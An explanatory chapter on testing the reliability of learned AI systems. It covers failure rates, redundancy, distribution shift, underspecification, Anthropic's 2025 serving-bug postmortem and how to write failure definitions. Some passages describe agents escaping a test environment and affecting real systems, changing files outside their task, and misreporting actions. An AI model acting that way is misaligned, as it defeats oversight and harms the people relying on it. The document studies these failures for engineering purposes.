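# Testing and evaluating learning systems whose failures are subtle and multiple

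## What conventional reliability engineering does and assumes

Reliability engineering deals with how often equipment fails in use and how to make it fail less often. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the mathematical theory of reliability to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. Electronics makers later adopted it. The Radio Corporation of America, a major manufacturer of electronic tubes, issued the first dossier on reliability prediction. According to the US National Academies, its models of component failure rates were the forerunner of MIL-HDBK-217, a military handbook that was a mandatory standard for decades.

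Engineers now apply the same discipline to systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include the perception software of a robotaxi and a language model that edits code. People who buy or regulate these systems want to know how often they will fail and under what conditions, as their predecessors did with pumps and radios. The vocabulary and arithmetic for answering already exist, but they rest on assumptions that a tester must know in order to check which still hold.

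### From fault to failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition that can lead to a failure but doesn't always. An error is a wrong state inside the system, caused by a fault, that may or may not affect the system's external behavior. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it should, or does what it should not, according to a definition written beforehand. This sequence from fault to error to failure follows *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues.

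A bedside alarm clock illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. The clock runs on mains power and has a backup battery with a loose contact. The loose contact is a fault, but it is dormant while the mains power stays on, so the owner may not notice it for years. One night the power drops out for a second at 2:20 a.m. Without the battery, the clock restarts from midnight, and the wrong time it now keeps is an error. The error has no consequence if the owner wakes at 3:00 and resets the clock, or if it is Saturday and the alarm is off. Otherwise, the clock shows 4:40 at 7:00 and the alarm does not ring when it should, which is a failure.

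Two faults had to meet here, the loose contact and the power cut, and either alone would have been harmless. A second alarm on a phone would have kept the error from mattering, which is why engineers add redundancy. The failure also travels onward. For whatever depends on the clock it is a fault in its own right, and if the owner drives the first train of the day, passengers may meet its consequences. And 4:40 is a perfectly ordinary time for a clock to show. A failure that raises no alarm because the output looks normal is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, and keep "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all.)

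### Failure rate, exposure and survival

A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use during which they occurred. Exposure is naturally measured in hours for a pump. For AI systems, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest the miles an autonomous vehicle drives or the number of times an algorithm is called. A rating such as "99 per cent reliable" is incomplete because it omits what they point out are the three key elements of a definition of reliability: the failure, the time and the environment.

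The failure rate, written λ (lambda), is the number of failures per unit of exposure among the units still working. If λ is constant, the surviving units lose the same fraction of their number in every hour, and the probability that a unit survives beyond time t is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

A pump with a constant failure rate of λ = 0.0001 per hour has a probability of exp(−λt) = exp(−0.01), or about 0.990, of running for 100 hours without failing. Of a thousand such pumps, roughly ten will fail during the run.

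The mean time to failure under this model is 1/λ, here 10,000 hours. NIST's *Exponential* gives the median as only 0.693/λ, so half the pumps will have failed by about 6,930 hours and only 37 per cent will reach 10,000. These figures assume a constant failure rate, but the rate changes over a product's life. For most products, a plot of failure rate against age is bathtub-shaped. The rate starts high, falls over some weeks or months, stays flat for a long period, and then climbs as materials wear out. The exponential formula describes the flat stretch. A pump with a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours may well wear out at 6,000, because the figure is based on its mid-life failure rate, not its lifespan.

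If pumps fail at a constant rate, an old pump that still works is as reliable as a new one, so running one pump for 10,000 hours provides the same exposure as running a hundred pumps for 100 hours each. At a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, the tester should expect about one failure in either case.

Engineers then combine the failure rates of the parts to get the failure rate of the system. If a plant needs both of two pumps, the probability that both survive is 0.990 × 0.990, or about 0.980. If either pump is enough, the pair fails only when both fail, which is the rule for parallel systems in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001). One pump fails within 100 hours with probability 0.00995. The square of that is about 0.0001, so the pair survives with probability 0.9999. A single pump would need a failure rate about a hundred times lower to do as well. Designers use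 this kind of redundancy to build extremely reliable systems from moderately reliable parts.

### What has to be true for the arithmetic to work

Reliability engineering depends on somebody being able to recognise a failure. According to NIST, the reliability engineer and the customer define what counts as one. For a pump, they can specify a minimum flow and measure it with a meter, which leaves little to argue about. More generally, though, Avižienis and colleagues write that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They note that a system can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users because the specification was wrong, and that people may discover this only from the consequences.

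The causes of failure must also be physical and roughly random. Seals corrode and bearings fatigue at rates that depend on temperature, load and small differences between units, so failure times vary. Across a large population, the variation is regular enough that engineers can predict how many pumps will fail in a year, though not when a particular pump will fail.

Conventional reliability engineering assumes that components can be analysed one at a time. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* starts with the rates of separate failure modes (the recognisable ways in which a part fails), combines them into a rate for each component, and then moves up to assemblies and systems. Traditional military prediction also starts with components. According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), each component has a failure rate, usually constant, which engineers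 adjust with independent "modifiers" for quality, operation and environment. Failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees, the standard tools for tracing a component's failure to its effect on the whole, start from separate components too. These methods deal poorly with problems that arise between parts that each work as designed.

Redundant parts must fail independently. Squaring the failure probability in the pump example is valid only if the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, say that separate chassis, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from the environment make this believable for computer hardware. Even then they call the assumption reasonable "but not provable or testable". Suppose that one pump failure in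 ten comes from dirt in a shared supply pipe, which stops both pumps at once. Engineers call the loss of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The probability of losing both pumps within 100 hours rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and nearly all of that risk comes from dirt. Adding a third pump on the same pipe would barely help, because the dirt would stop it too.

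Test conditions should resemble use, or differ from it in ways engineers can correct for. Good parts rarely fail in a test of practical length, so manufacturers often test them hot or at high voltage and convert the result to operating conditions. The conversion works when the added stress speeds up the same corrosion or fatigue that would occur in normal use. The conversion factor also depends heavily on the mechanism. In an example from NIST, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure 133 times if the process has an activation energy (the energy barrier the reaction has to cross) of 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597 times if it is 1.0. An engineer who assumes the wrong mechanism can be off by a factor of more than a hundred.

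Finally, the items tested must represent the items in use. A sample of pumps can stand for any pump made with the same design, materials and manufacturing process. If the factory changes its seal supplier, the old test results are for a pump it no longer makes.

### How ordinary software strained these assumptions

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, were concerned with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. They start by observing that software does not break or wear out. Its faults are design faults, present throughout its life, and a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. In that sense, they concede, the phrase "software reliability" is meaningless.

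Programs in service still fail at irregular times, as pumps do, and the irregularity comes from their inputs. If each input triggers a failure with a small probability p and the program receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p, this is nearly 1 − exp(−Kpt), which is the pump formula with λ = Kp. A control program that reads ten inputs a second receives 36,000 an hour, so a p of about 2.8 in a billion gives it the pump's failure rate of 0.0001 per hour.

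The resemblance is only in the formula. A pump's λ depends mostly on the pump, whereas p depends on both the program and its inputs. For example, a bug triggered only by temperatures below zero will never appear when a program processes outdoor readings from Singapore, but it may appear every day when the same code processes readings from Oslo in January. A software failure rate therefore applies only to inputs like those used to estimate it, and a thousand hours of repeating one routine provide hardly more evidence than the first hour. Butler and Finelli's derivation assumes a constant p, and they note that the analysis only gets harder without that assumption.

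Of the conventional techniques, redundancy suffers most when failures are not independent. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems with machine learning, contrasts software with the steel axles of a train, which break largely independently of one another. Software fails on the specific inputs that trigger a bug, so every copy fails on the same inputs. If one computer has a 0.990 probability of surviving 100 hours despite a design fault, two identical computers given the same inputs also have a 0.990 probability.

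One remedy is to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and put the versions' outputs to a vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any execution. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together during an hour is about 0.00000001. Without independence, it could be anywhere between zero and about 0.01. The whole claim to extreme reliability therefore rests on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Hardware breaks down according to physical laws, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and people who work from the same specification can misread it in the same place. Experiments with multiple versions have found more coincident failures than independence predicts.

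A long-running program can still degrade as it leaks memory or accumulates rounding errors, which Avižienis and colleagues call software aging. Many of the faults that remain in large programs are also elusive, meaning that they appear only under a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, so going back to an earlier state and trying again often succeeds. Hardware has design faults too, and makers of microprocessors keep publishing lists of them for as long as the chips are in use. The useful distinction is between random physical faults and design faults, and software has only design faults.

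Software also strained the remaining assumptions. Heat does not make a design fault appear sooner, as it does with physical wear. A faster computer can process more inputs in an hour, but no acceleration factor converts failure rates on abnormal inputs into failure rates on normal ones, because no physical decay links the two. A flow meter can show that a pump has failed, but software failures are harder to recognise. Butler and Finelli remark that a test often takes longer than real operation because somebody or something must decide whether each answer is correct. Software at first satisfies the assumption that the item tested is the item used better than pumps do, since each copy is exact. But when a programmer repairs a bug, every copy in service becomes a slightly different program from the one that passed the test. Statisticians have built reliability growth models to use evidence from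 before such repairs in estimating reliability after them.

For systems whose failure can kill, engineers make the reliability calculation part of a longer safety process. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a functional safety assessment that starts by analysing hazards and estimating their risks, then moves to mitigations, written safety requirements and design. The next steps are verification (checking that the team built the system correctly) and validation (checking that it built the right system), followed by maintenance and monitoring, with certification where the law requires it. Much of this process guards against design faults, which the survival formula cannot rule out.

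A test campaign supplies evidence for verification and validation, and its steps have a natural order. The team first writes down what will count as a failure and the conditions under which the system must work. It analyses how faults might combine, uses that analysis to choose test conditions, injects faults, and searches for failures too rare to turn up by chance. It scores repeated runs and checks that the scoring is sound. Then it works out whether the amount of testing is enough to support its intended claim, and someone decides whether to release the system and what to monitor afterwards.

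## How learned systems fail differently from machines and ordinary software

Ordinary programs violate several of the assumptions behind the pump calculations, and learned systems violate those and some others. The table shows how each usually behaves, though every row has exceptions.

| | Mechanical part | Conventional program | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the specification | Drawings, tolerances and rated limits | Written requirements, which programmers turn into rules | Training examples; written requirements cover mainly the system around the model |
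| Cause of failure | Wear, corrosion or overload, sometimes a design fault | A design fault that certain inputs trigger | Inputs that the training data covered badly, misleading patterns in the data, or faults in the surrounding software |
| Warning signs | Often noise, heat, leaks or falling output | Often none before the failure, though a crash is at least visible | Usually none; a wrong answer looks like a right one |
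| Repeatability | Failure times vary between units | The same input and internal state normally give the same failure | The same input gives the same mistake in most classifiers, but a language model's answers can vary from run to run |
| Effect of a repair | Returns the part to roughly its earlier condition | Changes the code that the programmer edits, sometimes with side effects | Retraining can change the response to any input |
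| Behaviour of identical copies | Fail at different times | Fail on the same inputs | Fail on the same inputs; models trained again from the same data can differ |

Caulkins (2004), in *What Makes Software Special*, uses a car to contrast machines with programs. An engine often makes odd noises before it gives out, whereas a program can work one moment and fail the next. An engine that starts at 10 and at 30 degrees Fahrenheit will very probably start at 20. A program that handles two inputs correctly may still fail on a third that seems to lie between them, because a small change in input can change its output abruptly. Caulkins allows for exceptions among machines, such as composite aircraft parts whose weakness even a careful inspection may miss.

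A classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, can also change its output abruptly. Its internal scores may change gradually as the input changes, but the category switches when one score overtakes another. A tester who has seen the model recognise a pedestrian in two photographs therefore cannot assume that it will do so in a third taken from halfway between them.

### Data as an incomplete specification

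A payroll program is based on a document that states the tax rules. Nobody can write a similar document for a pedestrian detector, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Instead, engineers collect images, and people draw a labeled box around each pedestrian. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output closely matches the labels. According to the National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples are the specification of such a component.

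This specification always has gaps, since no team can collect every camera image paired with every laser scanner reading. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the system responds smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this. There is even less to rely on for inputs outside the range of the examples. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train that detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training images contained neither.

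The specification can also be wrong. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a cyclist, the model learns from that image to treat the cyclist as background. A programmer who misreads a requirement can find the mistake by going back to the document. Here the label was the requirement, so somebody has to look at the image again to find the error.

### Shortcuts

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, even one a person would consider irrelevant. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Suppose that 95 per cent of the bear photographs in a collection contain snow and 95 per cent of the dog photographs do not. A model that detects only snow will be right 95 per cent of the time. It will do just as well on test photographs that the engineers set aside from the same collection,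 because the same pattern holds there. But it will label a bear in a summer forest as a dog and give no sign of the error.

Shortcuts like this can be hard to avoid by training better on the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the image did not contain, so the most accurate model on those images had to use the ink. The ink would not yet be there in a clinic where the model was helping doctors make that judgement, so a higher test score would have made testers more confident in a model that was worse for clinical use.

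### Rare cases traded for common ones

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a small improvement on a common case can outweigh a large loss on a rare one. For example, a hypothetical medical scanner might be trained on data that come 99 per cent from patients with typical anatomy and 1 per cent from patients with unusual anatomy. One version errs on 2 per cent of typical patients and 10 per cent of unusual ones, for an average error of 2.08 per cent. Another errs on 1.5 per cent of typical patients and 40 per cent of unusual ones, for an average of about 1.89 per cent. Training that minimises the average error will select the second version, although it errs four times as often on unusual patients.

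A high average accuracy can hide a complete failure on one group. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for trains that is 99.99 per cent accurate but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. This is possible if wheelchair users appear in only one image in ten thousand. A pump with the same reliability would have about a one in ten thousand chance of failing at each use, but with this detector nearly all passengers face almost no risk, while wheelchair users are almost certain to be missed.

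Engineers can counter this tradeoff by giving some errors more weight in training or, as the National Academies recommend, by setting a separate accuracy target for each situation in which the system will operate. Both remedies require someone to anticipate the rare case.

### Three causes of distribution shift

The National Academies distinguish three ways a difference can arise between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

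The training data may poorly cover some of the conditions the system is meant to handle. A model that learned to recognize stop signs from clear photographs has trouble with the same signs in harsh weather. Training it on more photographs taken in harsh weather would help.

Engineers sometimes train a model on simulated data, often because the real situation is rare and dangerous to stage. The model can then perform worse on real data. Adding more simulated data of the same quality does not close that gap, because the gap comes from differences between the simulator and reality.

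Finally, the mix of cases may change even though each case is familiar. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system that engineers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with many veterans or rural patients. Suppose the invented scanner above moves to a hospital where unusual patients make up 20 per cent of the intake instead of 1 per cent. The average error of the version selected in training rises from 1.89 to 9.2 per cent, whereas the rejected version would have reached only 3.6 per cent.

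Some shifts in the data happen slowly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, gives the examples of landscapes changing in satellite images and dirt accumulating on lenses. It adds that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. A maintenance engineer might regard that update as an improvement and see no reason to test the model again.

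Current methods cannot reliably flag inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the categories in its training data. For example, one that tells cars from lorries by their size may learn little about colour, and so treat a fire engine as an ordinary lorry. Teams can monitor inputs for drift after release, but a monitor that uses the same learned features may miss the same unfamiliar inputs.

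### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The mechanisms described so far would affect two models trained on the same data in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues identified a further problem they call underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

The paper introduces the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Infections grow at 0.2 per day both with β = 0.7 and D = 2 and with β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 5 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair,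 and about 48 per cent with the second. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on an arbitrary starting value.

The same happens with neural networks, which have far more parameters to fit. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on identical data with identical code. Only the random seed differed, which is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test images from ImageNet, a large public collection, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty would be about ten points apart. Accuracy on the standard images was little help in predicting which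 copies would do better on the altered ones, since the correlation between the two was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The team found a similar effect in a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage, performed similarly on familiar camera types. Their accuracy varied more on a camera type that was absent from training. The test set for that camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the team's statistical test indicated that the small sample alone did not easily explain the difference. A hospital with the new camera could receive a more or less accurate version and be unable to tell which from the standard test results.

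These experiments date from 2020, so the exact spreads are weak evidence about current systems. At the time, greater scale did not remove the effect. A larger classifier trained on much more data reached 46.2 per cent accuracy on images with altered contrast, compared with 9.1 per cent for ResNet-50, but copies of the larger classifier still varied by 1.9 points on those images, against 0.1 on the standard test. Repeating the experiment on one of today's largest models would require paying to train it many times.

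Models that differ in this way still have much in common. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, because they pick up the same spurious patterns. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues support this. Each ResNet-50 copy is wrong on about 24 per cent of the standard images, and two copies give different answers on only 16 per cent of them, so both must be wrong on at least 16 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 6 per cent. Training a second model on the same data therefore provides much less redundancy than adding a second pump, and the tester still has two models to test.

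### Repairs that change behaviour elsewhere

A mechanic can replace a worn seal without changing the rest of the pump, and a programmer can correct a line of code without changing the other lines, although some of them may have depended on the old behaviour. Retraining a neural network, however, can alter any of its parameters, and the same parameters help process many different inputs.

Suppose the scanner's engineers learn about the unusual patients and retrain the model with more weight on them. The error on unusual patients falls to 10 per cent, but the error on common patients rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent. In a hospital where 99 patients in 100 are common, the model now makes more mistakes in total. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does.

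Retraining may also change behaviour that engineers did not intend to change. In the ResNet-50 experiment, two copies that differed only in their seed would typically be about three points apart on pixelated images. An engineer who retrains a model with a new seed to correct its errors in fog may therefore also raise or lower its performance on pixelated images. A test that uses only foggy images will not detect this change.

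Some repairs avoid this by leaving the model unchanged. A team can block certain outputs with a filter, or withdraw an agent's permission to use a tool. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count such changes as repairs along with retraining, and ask for documentation and new tests of the affected parts after each repair. The affected parts are easier to identify after adding a filter than after retraining, when it is safest to assume that every part is affected.

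### Failures at several levels

In service, a model is one part of a larger system, and the same incident can involve faults in the model, in the software around it and in the way people supervise it. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels:

- **Component.** The model, its data or the servers that run it fail. The model makes a wrong prediction, for example, or a change in data format breaks an input. A well-known case is the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.
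- **Operational loop.** An agent, meaning a system in which a model carries out a task in steps with software tools, goes wrong in the sequence although each output looks plausible. It may choose the wrong tool, trust an outdated note in its memory, skip a check or retry without limit.
- **Agent conduct.** The agent's actions break a requirement of authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety or human oversight, for instance when it changes files outside the task it was given.
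- **Network and governance.** Several agents, or the organisation in charge of them, lose reliability together. Details disappear as agents summarise one another's work, or responsibility for an action becomes unclear. Agents that run on the same model also tend to fail together, a form of common-cause failure.

Failures in the operational loop are easy to confuse with failures in the agent's conduct because the same action can be both. An agent that skips a required check but does only what it was allowed to do has failed only in the loop. If the checks did not cover deletion, an agent that completes them all and then deletes a customer's records has failed in its conduct.

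Pan and colleagues use recent cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents affected real systems outside the intended test environment, to show how a single incident can involve failures at all four levels. An agent found a network path out, which they place at the component level. It then continued past the intended boundary, which was a failure of the loop's stopping checks. Its unauthorised effects on real systems were a failure of conduct, and the weak oversight of the test environment was a failure of governance. Closing the network path would have stopped that escape but left the other three weaknesses in place.

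An incident may even have no obviously faulty component. In another of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that has been replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search returned a document that matched the query, the model reported the document's contents, and the technician used the tool as intended. Each part would probably have passed a test on its own.

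The classification helps investigators look beyond the first fault, but it does not show how often each level fails. Pan and colleagues do not calculate rates from accounts of incidents, because such accounts seldom record exposure.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Unrelated faults can also overlap. In August and early September 2025, three such faults degraded the answers of Claude, the family of language models made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. All three were component-level faults in the software that served the models.

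Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own programming interface and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that engineers had set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31.

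Misrouting affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

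A second fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have had a low one. Some users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

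The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the model was set to always choose it. They added a workaround. The underlying cause was that some parts of the calculation used 16-bit precision and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. In late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), the engineers deployed a rewrite that corrected the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

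The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The results also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Like the loose battery contact in the alarm clock, the fault had stayed hidden until something else changed, which in this case was a correct repair.

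Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, its engineers made spot checks, and it released new versions to small groups of users first. Its evaluations still missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A model can write one odd token and still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that scores only the answer counts this as a success. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

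By a rough calculation, a benchmark might have shown little sign of the fault in the early weeks. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions had passed through the same routing as customers' requests. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, about eight questions would have gone to the wrong servers. If half of those had turned from right to wrong, the score would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points. Chance in the selection of questions alone gives a larger standard error, about 1.3 points for a model that answers 80 per cent correctly. A test that did not pass through the production routing could not have found this fault. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

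The overlap made diagnosis harder. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so together the reports looked like random degradation with no single cause. Some users had serious problems while others saw none. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not at first connect them with the change in load balancing, which seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

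Anthropic also had to fix the faults one at a time. It rolled back the TPU misconfiguration on September 2. On September 4 it deployed a routing fix and rolled back the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5, where it had first observed the compiler fault. User reports then led engineers to suspect that the fault also affected Opus 3, and they rolled back the change for that model on September 12. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. The company declared the incident resolved on September 17, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The routing fix did not reach Amazon's service until about then, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

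The postmortem is the company's own account, and the routing fault is the only one for which it gives the shares of requests affected. It also does not measure how much worse the affected answers were, so the total harm to users remains unknown.

### How much of this is ordinary software failure

A software engineer might object that little of this is new. Conventional programs also fail without wearing out, respond badly to particular inputs and give wrong results that look normal, and every copy has the same faults. Customers dispute specifications, and fixing one feature can break another. The Anthropic case supports the objection, since engineers traced the problems to a routing rule, a server setting and a compiler.

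The objection is right about many of the differences, which are differences of degree. Learned systems give plausible wrong answers more often than a payroll program does, but a payroll program can also underpay someone for years without raising an alarm. A repair to ordinary code can have distant effects, as the removal of Anthropic's workaround did, although engineers can usually narrow down where to look. Camera images vary far more than the entries on a tax form, but no tester could try every possible tax form either. Experience from software testing carries over in all these respects, and testers of learned systems need more of it.

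Learned systems differ in kind from machines and ordinary software in at least two ways. The first is what it means for the system to be correct. Butler and Finelli describe a program as either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. For a pedestrian detector, no written specification gives the right output for every image, and some errors are expected even when training goes as planned. A ResNet-50 that misclassifies 24 per cent of its test images has no broken line of code for a programmer to correct, because it is working as well as its data and design allow.

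Building a learned system twice from the same materials can produce two systems that behave differently. Compiling the same source code twice should produce programs that do the same thing, and engineers treat any difference as a fault in the build. Two ResNet-50 copies trained on the same images with the same code gave different answers to about half the pictures in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Engineers may get the same model every time if they fix the random seed, but the seed is an arbitrary choice, and repeating it gives them no reason to think it was a good one.

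The Anthropic faults were ordinary, but the learned model changed how they appeared. A conventional program that received the wrong character in the middle of a calculation would often have stopped or printed nonsense. Claude frequently continued and produced an acceptable answer, which helped the user but made the fault harder to find from the final answers.

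## Defining failure and testing the operating envelope

Suppose a robotaxi company has a log of 10,000 trips. On two trips the car touched something, on another 48 it broke a traffic rule without touching anything, and on another 250 it stopped and waited for a remote operator. If only contact counts as a failure, 99.98 per cent of the trips went well. Also counting broken rules lowers the figure to 99.5 per cent, and adding calls for help lowers it to 97 per cent.

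The conditions matter as much as the definition of failure. If 1,000 trips took place in heavy rain, and these included 40 of the 50 trips with contact or a broken rule, then 96 per cent of the rainy trips had neither, compared with almost 99.9 per cent of the dry ones.

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is valid only if it has a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. An AI system's envelope includes its intended users, its expected inputs, the tools it relies on and the hostile conditions it should withstand. The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It applies only to the configuration it was collected from, so even a new prompt can make it out of date.

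### Writing the failure definition

Pan and colleagues name the lack of an agreed definition of failure as one of the field's main obstacles. Without one, each team has to write its own. The two definitions below are illustrations with invented thresholds.

A robotaxi fails when, with nobody at the controls, it

- touches a person, a vehicle or an object;
- forces another road user to brake or swerve sharply;
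- enters or stays in a lane that signs, cones, standing water or a police officer have closed, even if it completes the trip without touching anything;
- blocks a moving lane for more than two minutes;
- drives on for more than ten seconds after conditions have left the envelope without starting to pull over.

An airline's customer-service agent that may explain fares, change bookings and pay refunds of up to $200 fails when it

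- gives information that contradicts the airline's current rules;
- changes a booking without the customer's confirmation;
- pays a refund before checking the customer's identity, even if the customer was entitled to the money;
- states a fare rule without looking it up, even if the rule is right;
- opens another customer's record;
- reports an action that it did not carry out.

Several of these items describe an unacceptable process that can end in the right result. For example, an agent might skip the identity check and still refund the right customer. Suppose it skips the check on 5 per cent of refund requests, and one request in 200 comes from an impostor. It will then pay an impostor without a check about once in 4,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 78 per cent chance of containing no such payment, so a tester who scores only outcomes will probably find nothing wrong, even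 though the test should contain about 50 skipped checks.

Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. A log of tool calls is better evidence because it shows whether the agent opened the fare rules before quoting them.

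They also count it as a success when a system detects that it cannot support an answer and hands the case to a person. Under that rule alone, an agent that handed over every request would have a perfect record. The definition therefore also needs a limit on handovers, such as no more than one in ten of the requests the agent has the authority to settle.

Failures also differ in severity, and the team should settle the classes before it sees any results.

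| Class | Robotaxi | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hits a person, or drives at speed into an area where people are working | Discloses a customer's personal data, or takes a harmful action that nobody can reverse |
| Serious | Hits an object at low speed, or enters an empty closed lane slowly | Gives wrong advice that costs the customer money, or pays a refund without an identity check |
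| Minor | Blocks a lane for a few minutes | States a correct rule without looking it up |

Each class of failure needs its own limit, because in a single weighted score a large improvement in minor failures could hide an additional critical one. The team must also decide whether to classify an event by the harm it did or by the harm it could plausibly have done. Actual harm is easier to agree on, but it depends on luck. A car that drives through a roadworks site at 60 mph does no harm if the workers are on a break, but might kill someone if it does the same an hour later.

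### Expanding the envelope step by step

Flight testers explore an aircraft's envelope from the middle outwards. Engineers first predict how the aircraft will behave at each speed and altitude. The pilot starts at a low-risk point, such as a moderate speed with plenty of height to recover in, and the team compares the measurements with the predictions. If they match, the pilot flies slightly faster. Otherwise, the team finds out why before going further, even if the aircraft handled well.

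Flutter shows why the comparison matters. It is a vibration of the wings or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can tear an aircraft apart. Testers shake the wing in flight and measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away; flutter begins when damping falls to zero. Suppose engineers predict damping of 5 per cent at 300 knots, falling by one percentage point for every 40 knots above that, leaving 2 per cent at the planned maximum of 420 knots. The test aircraft shows 4.9 per cent at 300 knots and 3.2 per cent at 340, where the prediction was 4. Both speeds are safe to fly, but a straight line through the two measurements reaches zero at about 415 knots, just below the planned maximum, so the team stops at 340.

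This works because damping, lift and similar quantities usually change smoothly with speed, so testers can use two nearby measurements to estimate what happens at the speeds between them and, less reliably, just beyond them. Some changes are abrupt, as when a wing stalls and suddenly loses lift, which is partly why testers keep the steps small.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the US Air Force compares expected with actual performance throughout its testing and sets thresholds and decision points in a master plan for each system. The chapter nevertheless concludes that the existing processes, which clearly separate developmental from operational testing, fail when applied to AI. A deployed model needs retraining as conditions change, and each new version needs testing under both the old conditions and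 the newly observed ones. Testers therefore have to retest points in the operating envelope that an earlier version passed.

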